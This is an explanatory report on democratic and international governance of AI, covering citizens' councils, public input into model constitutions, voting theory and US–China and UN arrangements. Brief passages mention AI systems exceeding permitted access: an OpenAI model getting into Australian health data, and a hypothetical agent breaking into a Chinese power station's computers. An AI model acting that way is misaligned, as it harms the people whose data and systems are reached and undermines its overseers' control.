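A model constitution is a document setting out the values and rules a developer trains its AI model to follow. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council that would choose three such constitutions. To win federal contracts, a developer would have to train the models it sold to the government on one of the three. Participation would be voluntary, but few developers would want to give up such a large customer.

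The Council would have 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select from constitutions submitted by AI companies, research organisations, universities and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would assess the submissions and could recall the Council if AI abilities changed. The next Council could keep, amend or replace the previous one's choices.

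This plan deals with the enforcement problem better than the assembly on pace does. Government purchasing already influences what companies build, and a president can set conditions on it without a new law. Trump did so in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. But a president who disliked the Council's choices could try to change the conditions in the same way, so Frazier's plan would be safer if Congress wrote it into law.

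The Council's influence could also be narrow. Frazier expects other customers to prefer models that meet the federal standard, but he would also let developers offer models trained to different standards, so a company could sell one version to the government and another to everyone else. A company could also choose the least demanding of the three approved constitutions, which would make that one the effective minimum. The constitutions would also cover only how a model behaves, not whether a company should release it.

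Control of the agenda is the most serious problem. Experts from government and industry would compile the briefing, and AI companies would submit some of the constitutions. A developer could therefore help teach the members how to judge its own proposal. The public route, which requires 100,000 signatures, offers some protection, though organised groups will find it easiest to use. Letting consumer groups, unions and critics of AI approve the briefing would help more, as would letting members amend a constitution before they adopt it.

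Fewer people could accept a two-year term than a few weekends of service, so refusals would bias the panel more unless members got good pay and a right to return to their jobs. Companies would also have two years to court 100 people whose names they knew, perhaps by hinting at well-paid jobs afterwards. Voters couldn't vote out a member who gave in, but a court or ethics body could remove members for corruption, and rules against gifts and later employment would reduce the temptation.

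Nobody could remove a member simply for bad judgement. This is deliberate, since members who feared removal would start to please whoever could remove them. Shorter terms would reduce the problem, as would letting Congress or the voters overturn the result, but each would also take power away from the Council. Removal hardly matters if an assembly has no power, but an assembly that could bind the whole industry would need some other check.

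### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that all 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups, and that a second session is due in New York in May 2027. Campaigners used the first session to launch a proposal for a Citizens' Track, which would give public deliberation a permanent place in these talks.

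University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026) describes a three-part system in which global institutions would seek the public's views, community assemblies around the world would discuss AI locally, and "docking points" would connect the two. A docking point is a fixed moment when officials have to hear from the public, such as before the agenda is settled or during a slot in the main meeting. Davies also wants the organisers to track what happened to each contribution and report back to the people who made it.

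This would address one weakness of Meta's forums, whose participants had no fixed way to find out whether they had changed anything. It would also include people a single assembly might miss, such as those without internet access. But local groups that organise their own assemblies may not recruit at random, and hundreds of meetings of interested people could be less representative than one assembly chosen by a well-run lottery. Someone would also have to summarise the meetings, and that person would have a lot of control over what diplomats hear.

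The campaign also had no dedicated budget for its next steps as of July, according to its interim secretariat, Connected by Data (2026), which hoped for hundreds of community assemblies before the next Dialogue. The campaign has collected more than 80 examples of public participation in AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants. This shows that people are willing to take part, but not whether anyone listened to them.

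One of the clearest successes Davies cites didn't use a lottery. In 2025 Britain's Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI. Teachers used a ready-made kit, and more than 1,000 pupils gave their views within six weeks. Many wanted to protect their relationships with teachers, and Davies, whose organisation worked on the project, says the results changed the government's standards for AI in schools. The department had asked for the pupils' views and could change the standards itself, whereas the UN Dialogue can't stop a company from releasing a model. Even a well-designed docking point there would bring citizens' views to people who lack the power to act on them.

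## Mass consultation and models trained on public input

A company can question tens of thousands of its users in a week, while an assembly of 100 people can take a year to organise. The company can also train a model on rules that members of the public have voted for. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried mass consultation. It reaches more people than an assembly, but most participants spend only minutes on it, and the company decides what to do with their answers.

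### How a public vote became a model's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024) believe the resulting model was the first language model trained on principles from the public.

The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. The model produces two answers to a prompt, a second model judges which answer fits a principle better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. The researchers trained one model on the principles Anthropic's staff had written for its Claude models and another on the public's principles, and kept the rest of the training the same.

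A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region, though it couldn't match them by race. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the same experiment, only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part. In pilot runs without this filter, people were confused and wrote irrelevant statements. The filter made the answers more useful but excluded people who knew little about AI and might still be affected by it.

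Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants normally had to vote on 30 before they could write one. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything this kind of training couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements.

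Software then grouped participants by how similarly they had voted. It found two groups, one about twice as large as the other. Each statement received a score called group-aware consensus:

score = (share of Group A that agrees) × (share of Group B that agrees)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 77% of all participants support it, but its score, which is the product of the two shares, is only 0.38. A statement that 87% of each group supports scores 0.76. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the second statement would pass. Because neither share can be more than 1, a statement needed the support of at least 72% of each group.

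*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The score protects minorities more than that suggests, since either group can block a statement, but it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. If a tenth of Group A objects to a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the statement scores 0.9 and passes. People with disabilities, for example, may be spread across both groups, and would then depend on other people's goodwill.

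The researchers set the cut-off only to match Anthropic's own constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

### How the two models compared

About half the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Their principles also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often warned against bad behaviour.

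Some proposals failed because few people wanted them, such as one that AI should be an ordained minister. Others failed because the two groups disagreed. For example, one statement put the common good ahead of individual rights and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, and neither passed. Keeping only widely shared principles leaves out the disputed questions, where people most need a way to decide.

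| Test | Model trained on the public's principles | Model trained on Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Reliance on stereotypes (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The stereotype test checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The difference in bias was especially large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. Anthropic describes the overall difference as "clear but small".

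People also compared the models for harmlessness, and the ratings differed by 22 points, which on the usual scale for such ratings means one model won about 53% of the comparisons. Huang and colleagues label this score "harmlessness" in their text but "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model did better. Anthropic's blog post reports no significant difference.

On questions from American opinion polls, the model trained on the public's principles was two to three percentage points less representative of every political group than the other model. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the public's principles on impartiality.

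None of these tests measured whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models, which it calls "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that public rules need not make a model less capable, but weaker evidence that the public controlled what the model did.

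### What reached Claude

Anthropic used at least one of the public's ideas in Claude 3, which it released in March 2024. According to the model card, the company added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

Anthropic didn't repeat the public vote when it replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors and acknowledges outside reviewers. Willison (2026) counted 15 outside contributors, two of them Catholic clergy. Anthropic says it sought feedback from experts and earlier versions of Claude, but doesn't mention any public consultation.

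The new constitution would also be harder to put to a vote than the old one, which was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains Anthropic's reasons, because the company thinks models use better judgement in unfamiliar situations when they understand why a rule exists. It is 84 pages long, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. A thousand people can't vote on 84 pages of connected argument in seconds, as they can on "AI should be respectful". A citizens' assembly that met over several weekends could read it and propose amendments.

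Anthropic has since begun talks with religious groups and others, and it hopes these talks might inform the constitution. They may improve the document, but Anthropic chooses who takes part.

### OpenAI's trials and Anthropic's interviews

OpenAI began with a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which paid outside teams to try out ways for the public to influence AI. Two years later it surveyed people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and published the results in *Collective alignment* (2025). For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question its own customers.

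| Consultation | People asked | Task or questions | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Design and test ways for the public to decide how AI should behave | OpenAI formed a team to continue the work |
| Model Spec survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts, and explain why | OpenAI adopted some changes to its rules, postponed some and rejected others |
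| Claude interviews, December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | What do you want from AI, has it helped, and what could go wrong? | Anthropic planned a study of users' wellbeing and named no new rule for Claude |

The ten teams in the grant programme received $100,000 each. When OpenAI announced the grants, it said the results would not be binding, at least for now. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

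The Model Spec survey came closer to a real decision. Participants ranked possible answers on subjects such as politics and sex without reading the Model Spec, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to it. People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, guessing would give 50%. Disagreements were most common over political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

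Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The reviewers also considered risks that the survey hadn't covered, such as whether looser rules would let people use the model for mass political manipulation. That was reasonable, because someone choosing between four answers to one question can't see what happens when millions of people ask it. But OpenAI didn't show the final proposals to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in them. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations.

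Anthropic's interviews were more open-ended. The interviewer, a version of Claude, asked set questions and then followed up on each person's replies. Other Claude-based tools sorted the answers. About 19% of people most wanted help doing better work, 27% worried about unreliable answers and 15% worried about how governments and companies would govern AI. Anthropic says the interviews reinforced work it was already doing. If so, their influence can't be separated from what Anthropic would have done anyway.

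All of these efforts are at L1 on the Democracy Levels scale, and no chief executive needed the participants' support.

### Why a group may have no consistent preference

Even a company that wanted to do exactly what the public asked might be unable to, because majority votes can form cycles, like the one among the customer, the hospital patient and the competitor. Suppose three people have to choose a chatbot's rule for responding when a user says he may harm himself. If they rank three possible rules differently, a majority may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

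| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Keep the conversation private | Tell the family | Call emergency services |
| Ben | Tell the family | Call emergency services | Keep the conversation private |
| Chloe | Call emergency services | Keep the conversation private | Tell the family |

Each ranking is sensible. Chloe may rank telling the family last because the family could be part of the problem. But Ana and Chloe prefer privacy to telling the family, Ana and Ben prefer telling the family to calling emergency services, and Ben and Chloe prefer calling emergency services to privacy, so every rule loses to another by two votes to one. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, described such cycles in 1785.

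If the three people vote on two rules at a time, whoever sets the order decides the result. If the first vote is between privacy and telling the family, privacy wins and then loses to emergency services. If the first vote is between telling the family and emergency services, telling the family wins and then loses to privacy.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that no way of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. Suppose there are at least three options, and a finite number of voters can rank them in any order. No method can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

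- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

Common voting methods tend to break the second condition. Suppose three people prefer rule A to B and B to C, while two people prefer B to C and C to A. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. B wins with seven points, ahead of A with six and C with two. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

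Public decisions can still be meaningful under Arrow's theorem. Majority voting meets all three conditions when there are only two options. With more options, it still gives a consistent result if the number of voters is odd, the options lie along a single scale, such as from the strictest rule to the most permissive, and each voter prefers rules closer to her favourite on either side of it. The theorem doesn't apply to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighted votes, because they use how much each option matters to people as well as how people rank the options.

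The theorem also does not support leaving decisions to a company. A chief executive who decides alone is consistent only by breaking the third condition, and a board that votes can end up in the same cycle as Ana, Ben and Chloe.

Collective Constitutional AI avoided cycles by asking people to judge each statement separately, but this postponed conflicts between statements. Ana, Ben and Chloe might all approve "protect users' privacy" and "get help for people in danger", and both would become principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to make trade-offs when principles conflict, and that settling these trade-offs needs much more human input.

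### Where the public could take part in building AI

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, to the whole process of building an AI system. It argues that people have an interest in decisions at every stage, though intermediaries such as consumer groups may have to represent the public on technical ones.

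| Stage | A question people could help decide |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Should anyone use AI for this purpose at all? |
| Data | Which material may the developer train on? |
| Labelling | Whose judgement counts when people label an example differently? |
| Architecture | How much accuracy is worth giving up for a system people can understand? |
| Objectives | How should training balance safety, fairness and cost? |
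| Fine-tuning | Which values should the model follow? |
| Evaluation and deployment | Do the test results justify a release? |
| Use | Which sources may the system consult, and what should it do when principles conflict? |

The public influenced only fine-tuning in Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's survey. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra belongs to the evaluation and deployment stage, where neither company has offered the public a vote.

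Different stages call for different voting methods. To set a numerical limit, Bachmann and colleagues suggest methods based on the median, the middle answer. Suppose five people give 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% as the highest acceptable failure rate. The mean and the median are both 3%. If the last person says 50% instead to raise the result, the mean rises to 12% while the median stays at 3%.

Bachmann and colleagues also propose ways to check whether public input made any difference. They describe an AI system as a function:

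Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ)

Suppose an AI system answers a user's request after being given the preferences that a number of people or groups have stated. If its answer is always the same whatever those preferences are, the system treats everyone equally by ignoring them all. A developer could produce one answer with the public's input and one without it, then ask the people who gave the input which they prefer. Something has gone wrong if they prefer the answer produced without their input.

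Huang and colleagues came close to this test when they compared their two models, but the raters were paid workers from another platform, not the 1,002 participants who had voted on the rules.

Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the account treats the developer as separate from the people with preferences, because the developer decides what the function is. The tests could show that a company ignores the public, but they couldn't make it stop.

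### Landemore's plan for a global consultation

Landemore's plan for a global AI constitution has three tiers, and the first is a quick online consultation. The tiers run at different speeds so that a draft exists even if there is no time for anything better.

In the first tier, models in the AI products people already use would ask them what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Other models would combine the answers into an interim draft within months. The draft would show where regions disagree, for example if Europeans cared more about privacy and Africans more about economic development.

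In the second tier, people would discuss the draft together online in real time, with AI facilitators. They could correct the reasons the models had given and replace recommendations they disagreed with.

The third tier consists of citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

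The plan begins with AI companies because of their reach. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and Google and Meta each report around 900 million or more monthly users of their AI products. Landemore argues that no government or international body has ever been in two-way contact with so many people at once. Anthropic's interviews, which reached 80,508 people in one week, support the practical part of her argument.

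### Users who differ from everyone else

Nearly half of Anthropic's interviewees lived in North America or Western Europe, which have less than a tenth of the world's population. Organisers can correct that imbalance by giving more weight to answers from other regions, but it is harder to correct for differences between people who use AI and their neighbours who don't.

In a survey of 51,993 Americans by Anthropic (2026), which included people who never use AI, 64% worried about job losses. The figure was 54% among people who used AI at work every day and 70% among people who didn't use AI. A consultation of these daily users would therefore understate the national figure by ten points, however many of them took part. The bias depends on the question, though. Among the heaviest users, 74% wanted the government involved in AI, close to the 71% of Americans overall.

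The first tier would miss the more than two billion people who have no internet access. It would also miss most Chinese people unless Chinese companies joined, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. Landemore invites Chinese companies to join, but their government would have to allow it.

Landemore concedes that a draft based on unrepresentative users would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. The comparison is fair, but American women waited more than 130 years after the US Constitution took effect for a guaranteed right to vote. If time is as short as Landemore fears, the first tier may be the only one that happens.

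### AI systems that interpret the answers

Nobody can read a billion interviews, so the first tier depends on AI to summarise them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society. The models also tended to reduce the diversity of moral views.

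A large sample doesn't correct systematic errors in how a model summarises people's answers. Suppose 8% of people want a rule that protects a religious practice, and the model files half of their answers under "other". The published figure will be 4%, however many people take part.

The results of existing consultations can depend on the AI models used to conduct and interpret them. Claude conducted and classified Anthropic's interviews and helped choose the quotations that Anthropic published. OpenAI warns that its estimate of how much people agree with the Model Spec depends on which model interprets the document.

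Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they took and dropped. The debate would help less if the models made the same mistakes, as with panels of AI reviewers. A few companies would also control all the models.

Checks by people seem more reliable. Researchers from several countries could read a random sample of 1,000 interviews and compare their classifications with the AI's. Participants could also vote on the draft, which would catch some errors the researchers missed. Huang and colleagues published participants' anonymised votes, so anyone can recalculate the scores. Personal interviews are harder to publish safely, so independent access to them matters more.

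### Companies that own the process

Under Landemore's plan, the companies being discussed would also host the discussion. They could choose the wording, decide which answers count as relevant and delay an embarrassing result. In the 2023 experiment, the organisers removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because changing the model's principles couldn't make the model do so. The reason was sound, but the participants had no chance to dispute it.

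A company that runs its own consultation may still publish criticism of itself. Anthropic published its finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%. These results are also a reason for someone other than an AI company to run the consultation.

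Landemore proposes that the United Nations convene the final assembly and make sure that companies don't end up owning what they started. But that protection comes in the third tier, when the companies' models would already have written the first draft and everyone else would be amending it. An independent body could instead approve the questions and hold the data from the beginning, while the companies provided only access to their users.

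The companies would also have to say in advance what they would do with the result. Landemore asks Dario Amodei to open the next revision of Claude's constitution to the people it affects. Anthropic could promise a public response to every proposal, as the Irish government did for its Constitutional Convention. It could go further, to L2, by promising to adopt the proposals by default. Neither promise would give the public a say in whether to release Claude.

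## Which countries have a say

An OpenAI model got into Australia's health data, but an Australian patient can't vote for the US Congress, California's attorney general or OpenAI's directors. The all-affected principle would give her a say, though in practice she can vote only for an Australian government, which has no part in those institutions.

Holding back a model also affects other countries. In 2026 the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Brookings, many countries in an American-led technology partnership then wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

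Few countries have much influence over frontier AI because the computers that train it are in few places. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel reported on who has the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

| | Share of world population | Share of this computing power |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 75% |
| China | 17% | 15% |
| Everyone else | 79% | 10% |

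The United States has well over 100 times as much AI computing power per person as the countries outside the top two. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, and most of their closest rivals, such as DeepSeek, are Chinese.

Africa has about 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM reported in October 2026. Major models support only 42 of the continent's roughly 2,000 languages, and only four of those consistently. A developer could therefore test a model thoroughly in English and still know little about how it behaves in most African languages. Kofi Yeboah of the Mozilla Foundation told Capital FM that the gap in who decides will be harder to close than the gap in infrastructure. He sits on a new six-member council that will advise African governments on AI but has no power to regulate.

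### Who takes part and what they can enforce

Governments could share decisions about AI through UN bodies or through talks between the United States and China, both of which already exist. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a coalition of democracies. Countries could also share power through unequal votes, as they do in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble.

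| Arrangement | Who takes part | How votes count | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts from all the UN's regions | The experts don't vote for their governments | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Any of 193 member states, plus companies, researchers and civil society | It doesn't vote on rules | Nothing |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Each can block | Nothing that either refuses |
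| Coalition of democracies | Governments that trust one another | Undecided | Members could block releases at home and deny chips to outsiders |
| IMF | 191 countries | Mostly by economic size | Conditions on countries that borrow |

### One vote per state, per person or per dollar

The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with about 1.46 billion, so each Tuvaluan has about 146,000 times the voting weight of each Indian. The 97 smallest members could outvote the other 96 while representing less than 5% of the world's people.

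If each government had one vote per inhabitant, the large countries would dominate instead. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil have just over half of the world's people, so their seven governments could outvote all the others.

| | One vote per state | One vote per person | IMF votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 16.5% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | 6% |
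| India | 0.5% | 18% | 2.6% |
| Tuvalu | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| Africa's 54 states | 28% | 18% | 6–7% |

Weighting countries' votes by population doesn't necessarily give people a voice, because their governments would cast the votes. China's government would control 17% of the votes without having won a competitive election. An Indian who disagreed with her government would still add weight to its position.

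Each IMF member has the same small number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its financial contribution, which depends largely on the size of its economy. The most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them alone. In 2010 the members agreed to shift some votes towards China and other growing economies. The US Congress didn't approve the change until December 2015, and it took effect the following month.

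The IMF can impose conditions because borrowers need its money. Countries that don't need a loan, including the United States and China, can ignore its advice. An AI body could similarly offer chips or models to countries that followed its rules, but it would have the least influence over the countries that build frontier models, since they already have both.

Weighting votes by computing power would be worse for everyone else. With 75% of the votes, the United States would win every decision that needed a simple majority. A 90% threshold would give China a veto too, but the two countries would then have exactly 90% between them, so the other countries' votes could never change the result.

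Giving every state an equal vote can't make a powerful country obey. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against, but the Assembly can't make American companies or officials act on the panel's findings.

### What the Geneva meeting produced

The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). Its preliminary report found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Governments that disagree about policy may find such a report easier to accept, but they still have to decide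 how to respond.

They had their first chance to discuss it at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption.

The meeting ended without a treaty or a vote. Its main product was a non-binding summary in which the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, described points on which they saw views converging. One was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.

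The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments gave top priority to building up countries' abilities, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so it makes sense that they care more about getting computers and training people to use them. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in its statement to the meeting for financing and measurable progress. A body that gave every state an equal vote might therefore spend more effort on sharing AI than on deciding which models are too dangerous to release.

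At a Brookings discussion later that month, several people saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the talks too abstract. The Dialogue may not last long enough to settle the question, because it currently has a mandate for only one more session, although the panel has a three-year term.

### What the United States and China agreed

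Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

The channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power station's computers, Beijing might think it was under attack. A quick call from Washington could help, but only if Washington knew what had happened and Beijing believed the explanation.

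For that to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, as the consultant Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then need to agree which incidents to report to each other, and to employ technical staff at both ends. The United States still has no federal law that requires AI companies to report incidents. Even with all this in place, Australia would get no warning through the channel, because the agreement covers only the United States and China.

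Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. But neither side announced a major breakthrough, and according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the scope of the incident channel was still unclear.

The most specific result concerned weapons. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, it is hard to tell what the agreement covers. For example, a commander who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision, but that may not make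 the decision safer.

The two governments also kept competing. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to American AI chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

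### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes giving governments the power to block unsafe models. He also wants democracies to coordinate their rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. He hopes all countries will eventually take part, but doesn't make that a condition for starting.

Members of a coalition of democracies could enforce a rule at home through their own courts and regulators. Governments that already trust one another may also find it easier to share sensitive test results. The coalition would at least answer to voters in its member countries, whereas in a deal between the United States and China, only the US government would answer to voters.

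*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a more ambitious version, in which democracies first win the race to build advanced AI and then use their lead to press other countries to accept limits on it. According to the paper, supporters treat China as a serious contender and don't confidently predict that the democracies will win. This version also gives the democracies a reason to keep racing, since slowing down could lose them the lead the plan depends on.

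Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, makes the main case against the coalition in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). He argues that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their governments were members. Inspectors need access to wherever the danger is, which may be in countries the coalition doesn't trust. Poorer countries with weak hospitals and cyber defences could suffer most from an accident, yet the essay he criticizes mentions them only as possible recipients of benefits. He thinks governments are unlikely to cooperate with rules they had no part in writing.

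Ryan acknowledges that inspections are hard to agree on. In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a plan to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. He proposes starting to design inspections for AI early. That would help with the technical problems, but the 2001 plan failed partly because the United States opposed it, and an earlier start wouldn't necessarily change a government's position.

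Pax Silica, the American-led partnership whose members worried about losing access to Fable 5, is the closest thing to Amodei's coalition. It aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and 24 signatories have accepted its non-binding declaration. They include Kazakhstan, which few people would call a democracy, so a country's usefulness to the supply chain seems to matter more than whether it is democratic. China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. People at the Brookings discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and one view was that the organization was more about appearances than commitments.

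### A few capable countries or all of them

A small group can start sooner. The UN committed to a global dialogue on AI in September 2024 and held the first session in July 2026, while Trump and Xi agreed to their own dialogue during a three-day visit. Two months later, though, the two governments still hadn't defined what counts as an incident, so a quick agreement may leave the difficult work undone.

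Enforcement is a stronger argument for a small group. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and either government could order a company on its territory to stop training or releasing a model. Fiji could vote for a worldwide pause but couldn't enforce it. A group of two or ten also has fewer members who can block a decision.

The American chip rule of November 2026 shows why even the most powerful country needs other countries' help. The United States had already restricted sales to China, but Chinese companies could rent the chips in third countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule therefore requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. Those countries have little reason to help enforce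 a rule that their voters had no part in making.

Chips are a more effective incentive for countries to enforce safety tests when access to them depends on a country's conduct rather than its form of government. Suppose a country could earn 5 by hosting a developer that wants to avoid the tests, at a risk to itself worth 1, for a net gain of 4. If a coalition offers chips worth 6 to any country that enforces the tests, the country does better to refuse the developer. But if the coalition would deny it chips whatever it did, because it isn't a democracy, it loses no chips by hosting the developer and still gains 4.

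Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, uses aviation to argue for wide membership. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), she credits the International Civil Aviation Organization, founded in 1944, with helping make flying much safer. Better engines and radar helped too. Countries had a strong reason to follow the organisation's standards, because an airline needs permission to land abroad. A company can offer an AI model over the internet without landing anywhere, so governments would have to create a similar incentive, for example by refusing to buy models that hadn't passed agreed tests.

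Ryan's preferred precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both rivals and allies joined. The treaty also shows how a small group can begin an agreement that many countries later accept. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then bargained for changes, including a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, although India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons. The nuclear powers still have their weapons, and many other members complain that the disarmament promise has not been kept.

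An AI agreement could begin in the same way, with the United States and China defining an incident and deciding how to check each other's reports. Other countries could then ask for something in return for enforcing the rules, such as warnings about incidents, access to models or compensation for harm. They would have more bargaining power if they negotiated together, and while the two governments still needed their data centres, minerals and markets.
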